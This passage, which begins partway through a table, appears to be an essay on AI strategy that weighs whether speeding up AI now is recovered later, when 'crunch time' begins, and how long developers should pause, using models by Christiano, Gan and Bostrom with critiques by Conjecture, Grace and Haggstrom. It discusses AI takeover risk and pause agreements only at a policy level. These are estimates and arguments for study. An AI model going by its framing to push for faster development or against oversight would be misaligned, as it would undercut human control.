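|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Month 36 | +4 units | 0 |
| 50% | Month 35 | +1 unit | −3 units |
| 0% | Month 34 | −2 units | −6 units |
| −50% | Month 33 | −5 units | −9 units |

If the first jump leads to further acceleration, payback is negative, as in the last row. In the calendar case, payback can only reduce the loss, because researchers would have had the recovered month anyway.

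The capability case produces a gain only if the slowdown comes late. If progress slowed before the stronger models arrived, they would arrive in month 23 and the productive stage would last its usual 12 months. The total would be 23 + 36 = 59 units, a loss of 1.

Payback also depends on the kind of advance. Christiano thought it was especially high for fairly obvious ideas such as RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason step by step before it answers). Developers could add such an idea quickly once they noticed it, so leaving it undiscovered would delay AI only briefly. By the same reasoning, an extra chip factory should have much less payback, because nobody can build one in a few weeks to catch up.

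### When acceleration stopped being worthwhile

In 2023, Christiano judged that faster AI progress had probably changed from good to bad around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. He thought the world would probably have been better off if developers had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but progress after that would have been slower, because developers would already have made the easy improvements and been paying for larger training runs. Society would have had longer to respond to a visible danger.

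By 2023, he considered further acceleration harmful on balance, though less harmful than it would seem if one ignored the research time gained back later. He wasn't sure even of this, because speeding up AI in 2023 might prove beneficial if really good safety work had not yet begun. But he added that acceleration could do serious harm if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

The break-even rule gives a different answer as the deadline approaches, because the months researchers lose become almost as productive as the months they would regain later. Once the two are equally productive, researchers break even only if they regain as many months as they lost.

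Conjecture agreed that acceleration had become harmful, but put the turning point at GPT-2, a year earlier. Its main objection was that AI capabilities grow roughly exponentially, so a small early push has large effects later. A graph in its post shows a slightly raised curve reaching the level of lethal AI well before the original curve.

That argument is weaker than it looks on the graph. If capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10 percent, AI reaches every later level about 1.7 months early, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. Under exponential growth alone, the lost time therefore stays constant and is never recovered. Conjecture also wrote that progress often follows an S-curve, growing exponentially until a line of research runs out. If the current line ran out before AI became dangerous, using it up sooner could recover some of the lost time.

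Conjecture had a stronger argument when it doubted that developers would soon have found the same ideas anyway. Chain-of-thought prompting took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it was widely known, labs trained models to reason this way and the models' abilities improved a lot. Christiano wanted to avoid an "overhang", a stock of unused abilities that could suddenly become available. Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is no different from discovering new capabilities, and that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe. If an idea would have stayed obscure until after the deadline, publicizing it gains no research time later.

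Conjecture argued in a reply in the comments that the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn the whole field towards ever larger language models, and that without those two models researchers might have chosen an approach that was easier to make safe. If so, the harm from GPT-2 and GPT-3 goes beyond lost months. But Conjecture conceded that some other approaches would have been worse.

### What the history of technology suggests

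A researcher at AI Impacts contributed unpublished data to the discussion. The group had compared two simple accounts of how technologies improve. In the first, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, so a technology that gets ahead of the trend should slow down until the trend catches up. In the second, advances come at random times and add up, so a large advance leaves the technology permanently ahead.

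For example, suppose a technology improves by 20 percent a year and a breakthrough suddenly improves it by 44 percent, which is two years' worth of progress. If the technology then returns to its old trend, it will improve little for two years, and the lead will be gone. If the breakthrough adds to the usual progress instead, the technology will keep improving by 20 percent a year from its new level and stay two years ahead. Christiano's estimate is halfway between, with the lead shrinking to one year.

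In data on AI and other technologies, the researcher saw no sign that a large advance affected the later percentage rate of progress. This is only slight evidence against payback, because the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had not done rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also still exponential, so they are weak evidence about a technology that is running out of easy improvements. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right.

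### Computing power and AI that speeds up AI research

Growing computing power is one of the clearest reasons to expect payback. One way to estimate its effect is to use Gan's model of AI development, which covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. A lab's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

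Suppose a discovery on the first day puts the lab where it would otherwise have been two months later. Gan's equations imply that the lab reaches the end of the period only about 0.8 months early, so it loses about 60 percent of its initial lead. The discovery saves two months of work at the lab's initial computing power. By the end, the lab has eight times as much computing power, which alone makes it work 2.8 times as fast, so it could do the saved work in less than a month.

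This result assumes a growth rate that Gan bases on the long-run trend in the computing power used to train models. If a lab's computing power doubled only once a year, payback would be a little under 40 percent. If it stopped growing, this source would provide no payback.

AI that helps with AI research doesn't cancel the payback in this model. The lab gets better research assistants sooner, but the two-month head start already includes that benefit. Payback becomes negative when an advance also raises the growth rate of something else. For example, if a more impressive AI model attracts more customers and investors, the lab can buy more chips than it otherwise could. A tool that makes all later research 10 percent faster also has a growing effect. It doesn't put AI further ahead on the day of its release, but it shortens 36 months of work to less than 33.

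METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before shows that the advances of earlier years haven't led to an overall slowdown. Those advances may still have slowed current progress, which might have been even faster if developers had made fewer of the easy discoveries earlier. But the estimate does weaken one of Christiano's reasons for expecting this effect. He expected AI progress to have to wait while people learned the field, and AI systems now do some of those people's work. Developers still have to wait for chips, electricity and long training runs.

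Growing computing power also makes a pause less effective. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out, a lab that slows down or stops has more computing power when it reaches each later level of capability. By Gan's equations, if a lab stopped for 12 months at the start and then put its usual half of its computing power into capabilities research, it would make the 18-month period's progress in about 11 months. The pause would delay the end by only about five months. Safety researchers would gain a year with the early models but lose nearly seven months with the later ones, which could be a bad trade if the later months are much more productive.

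The lab could avoid this by not rushing to catch up. Gan calculates that after a year's pause, the lab could follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could put the rest into safety research and keep the full year's delay. A lab can therefore partly choose how much of the delay to keep, but a company racing against rivals would have little reason to hold back.

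### Whether today's months are early or late

In November 2026, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, according to Forbes Australia. In 2023, he had said that acceleration could do serious harm if the danger was very close. If he is right about the next three years, his low estimate in 2018 of the value of a week is a poor guide to its value now.

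Months lost today could still fall in the early, less productive stage of research. The 60-unit example also has a deadline three years away, and its first two years are much less productive than its last. But AI already helps with safety research, which narrows the gap in productivity between now and later. If late months are five times as productive as today's, researchers need to regain at least 20 percent of the lost time later to break even. If the most productive stage has already begun, they need to regain all of it.

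A close deadline also leaves less time to recover lost research time. Suppose an acceleration removes a year of research time now and would return half a year in the 2030s, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe before then. The expected return falls from 50 to 30 percent of the lost year, so to break even, research time in the 2030s would have to be about 3.3 times as valuable as it is now, instead of twice as valuable.

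Early research may have another benefit if the danger builds up gradually. Gan gives each month of AI development its own risk of catastrophe, and a safety method discovered now lowers that risk for every later model. Gan therefore examines a plan in which the lab first delays development and devotes all its computing power to safety for a while. It then develops AI on the original schedule and puts any spare computing power into more safety research.

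In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on forecasters' judgments, and the main scenario assumes that safety research with the same computing power is no more productive later than at the start.

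### Saving delay for crunch time

People who expect late months to be far more valuable often want to save any delay for crunch time. In *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman lists reasons why time may be worth more then. Researchers will know better what the critical models look like and which problems matter. The safety field will probably be larger, and governments and companies may be more willing to act. But he adds that more people will be competing for influence, and that the exact difference in value is unclear even for a single goal such as technical research.

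He doesn't think gaining time now usually means giving it up later. A law that slows dangerous AI today, for example, makes similar laws more likely in future. The main exception is a leading lab's head start over its rivals. If the lab uses three months of a six-month lead to slow down now, it has only three left for crunch time. A temporary ban on very large training runs could also shrink the lead, because it would stop the leaders while other labs caught up. Raising the price of computing power would slow all labs by similar amounts and leave the lead intact.

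In a later debate about pausing AI, Stein-Perlman thought people would recognize crunch time about a year in advance, by noticing that models had almost dangerous abilities. Others asked what signs he was waiting for, and one argued that crunch time had already begun with GPT-4. If people can't agree on when it starts, they may wait to slow AI development until it is too late.

Grace discusses payback and saving delay for later as possible reasons to let AI develop quickly now. She finds them plausible but knows of no decisive analysis of either, and thinks each could go either way. She advises people to rely less on complicated arguments the less they have thought about them. Slowing a dangerous technology is good under many different assumptions, while speeding it up to gain safer time later helps only if a particular theory is right.

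She also argues that an early year of delay can lead to more. Public opinion can change quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, and so can relations between governments. If a year's delay gives people time to become worried, they may agree to a longer one. The early delay would then grow instead of shrinking through payback. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse another one when it would do more good. Neither has data on which is more likely.

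### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In his launch model, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

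When people can also wait, the answer depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and g the fraction of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year. After t years, the risk is p₀ × (1 − g)^t. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. With an initial risk of 50 percent, people should launch immediately if g is 1 percent, wait 9.4 years if it is 10 percent, and wait 3.9 years if it is 50 percent. If researchers could remove 99 percent of the risk each year, a wait of about 12 months would be enough.

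A fuller version lets the rate of safety progress change over time. It also discounts future years, treats life after superintelligence as twice as good, and gives each extra year less weight the longer a life already is. In one setting, the initial risk is 50 percent and AGI is five years away. Bostrom assumes researchers remove 5 percent of the remaining risk per year until then. Once they have the real system, they remove it at a rate of 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months and 25 percent for the following year. After that, the rate drops back to 5 percent a year and eventually to 2 percent.

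The best pause in this setting is 1.3 years, which is how long the fast progress lasts. At these rates, the risk falls from 50 to 39 percent during the five early years and then to 20 percent during the pause. If people can also shorten the early stage, the best strategy in the model is to skip it and still pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch 3.7 years before the original date for AGI, with a risk of 26 percent.

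The fast plan scores better in the model, despite the extra 6 points of risk, because waiting counts as a large loss. Adding one early year to the plan would lower the risk at launch by about 1.3 points, but 2.5 percent of the people alive today would die during that year. This death rate comes from spreading deaths evenly around an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is less than 1 percent, since 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. At the actual rate, the extra year would be better on deaths alone, although the lower value placed on future years would still favour speed.

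In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to counting only people alive today, because many of them care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

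Other readers complained that the person-affecting premise nearly guarantees the conclusion. Bostrom replied to critics that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that several of his earlier papers had taken the opposite perspective. He also writes in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Another reader pointed out that new medicines might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this could justify waiting for decades but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

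Most of these objections concern how much risk to accept for the sake of speed. They don't affect the assumption that time with the real system is far more productive. In Bostrom's setting, where the rates are assumed rather than measured, a month of research just after AGI-ready systems exist removes about 23 times as large a share of the risk as a month in the early stage. A month during the following year removes about six times as large a share. By the break-even rule, recovering 4 to 18 percent of the lost time in those periods would make up for the early loss.

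### Whether the late pause would happen

Hurrying through the early stage is much riskier if the later pause doesn't happen. The table applies Bostrom's rates to the same setting, with an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Early stage | Full pause of 1.3 years | Pause of 3.6 months | No pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes five years | 20% | 27% | 39% |
| Skipped | 26% | 35% | 50% |

Skipping the early years adds 6 points of risk if the full pause happens and 11 if it doesn't. The early years are therefore worth more to people who doubt that developers will stop at the end.

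Bostrom thinks the simplest pause would be for the leading developer to use up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says the leaders are at most a few months apart. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Even a year is shorter than the 1.3-year pause. The leader might still manage the first 3.6 months of that pause, which are the most productive.

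A longer pause would need an agreement. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they could both suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. He also warns that development could move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, that better chips and algorithms could accumulate until the pause ended, and that leaders might keep postponing the launch.

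In another version of the model, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another 20 percent. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response.

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a global ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They don't want to rely on a pause at the last moment. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If he is right, a single careful company could gain very little time by stopping.

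Soares's 2022 argument about serial research gives another reason for doubt. He expected earlier methods to stop working as AI becomes much more capable. If they do, the months with the real system might not bring the rapid progress that Bostrom assumes. If the work takes 25 years of steps that each depend on the one before, a pause of 1.3 years covers about a twentieth of it, so most of the work has to be finished before the pause begins.
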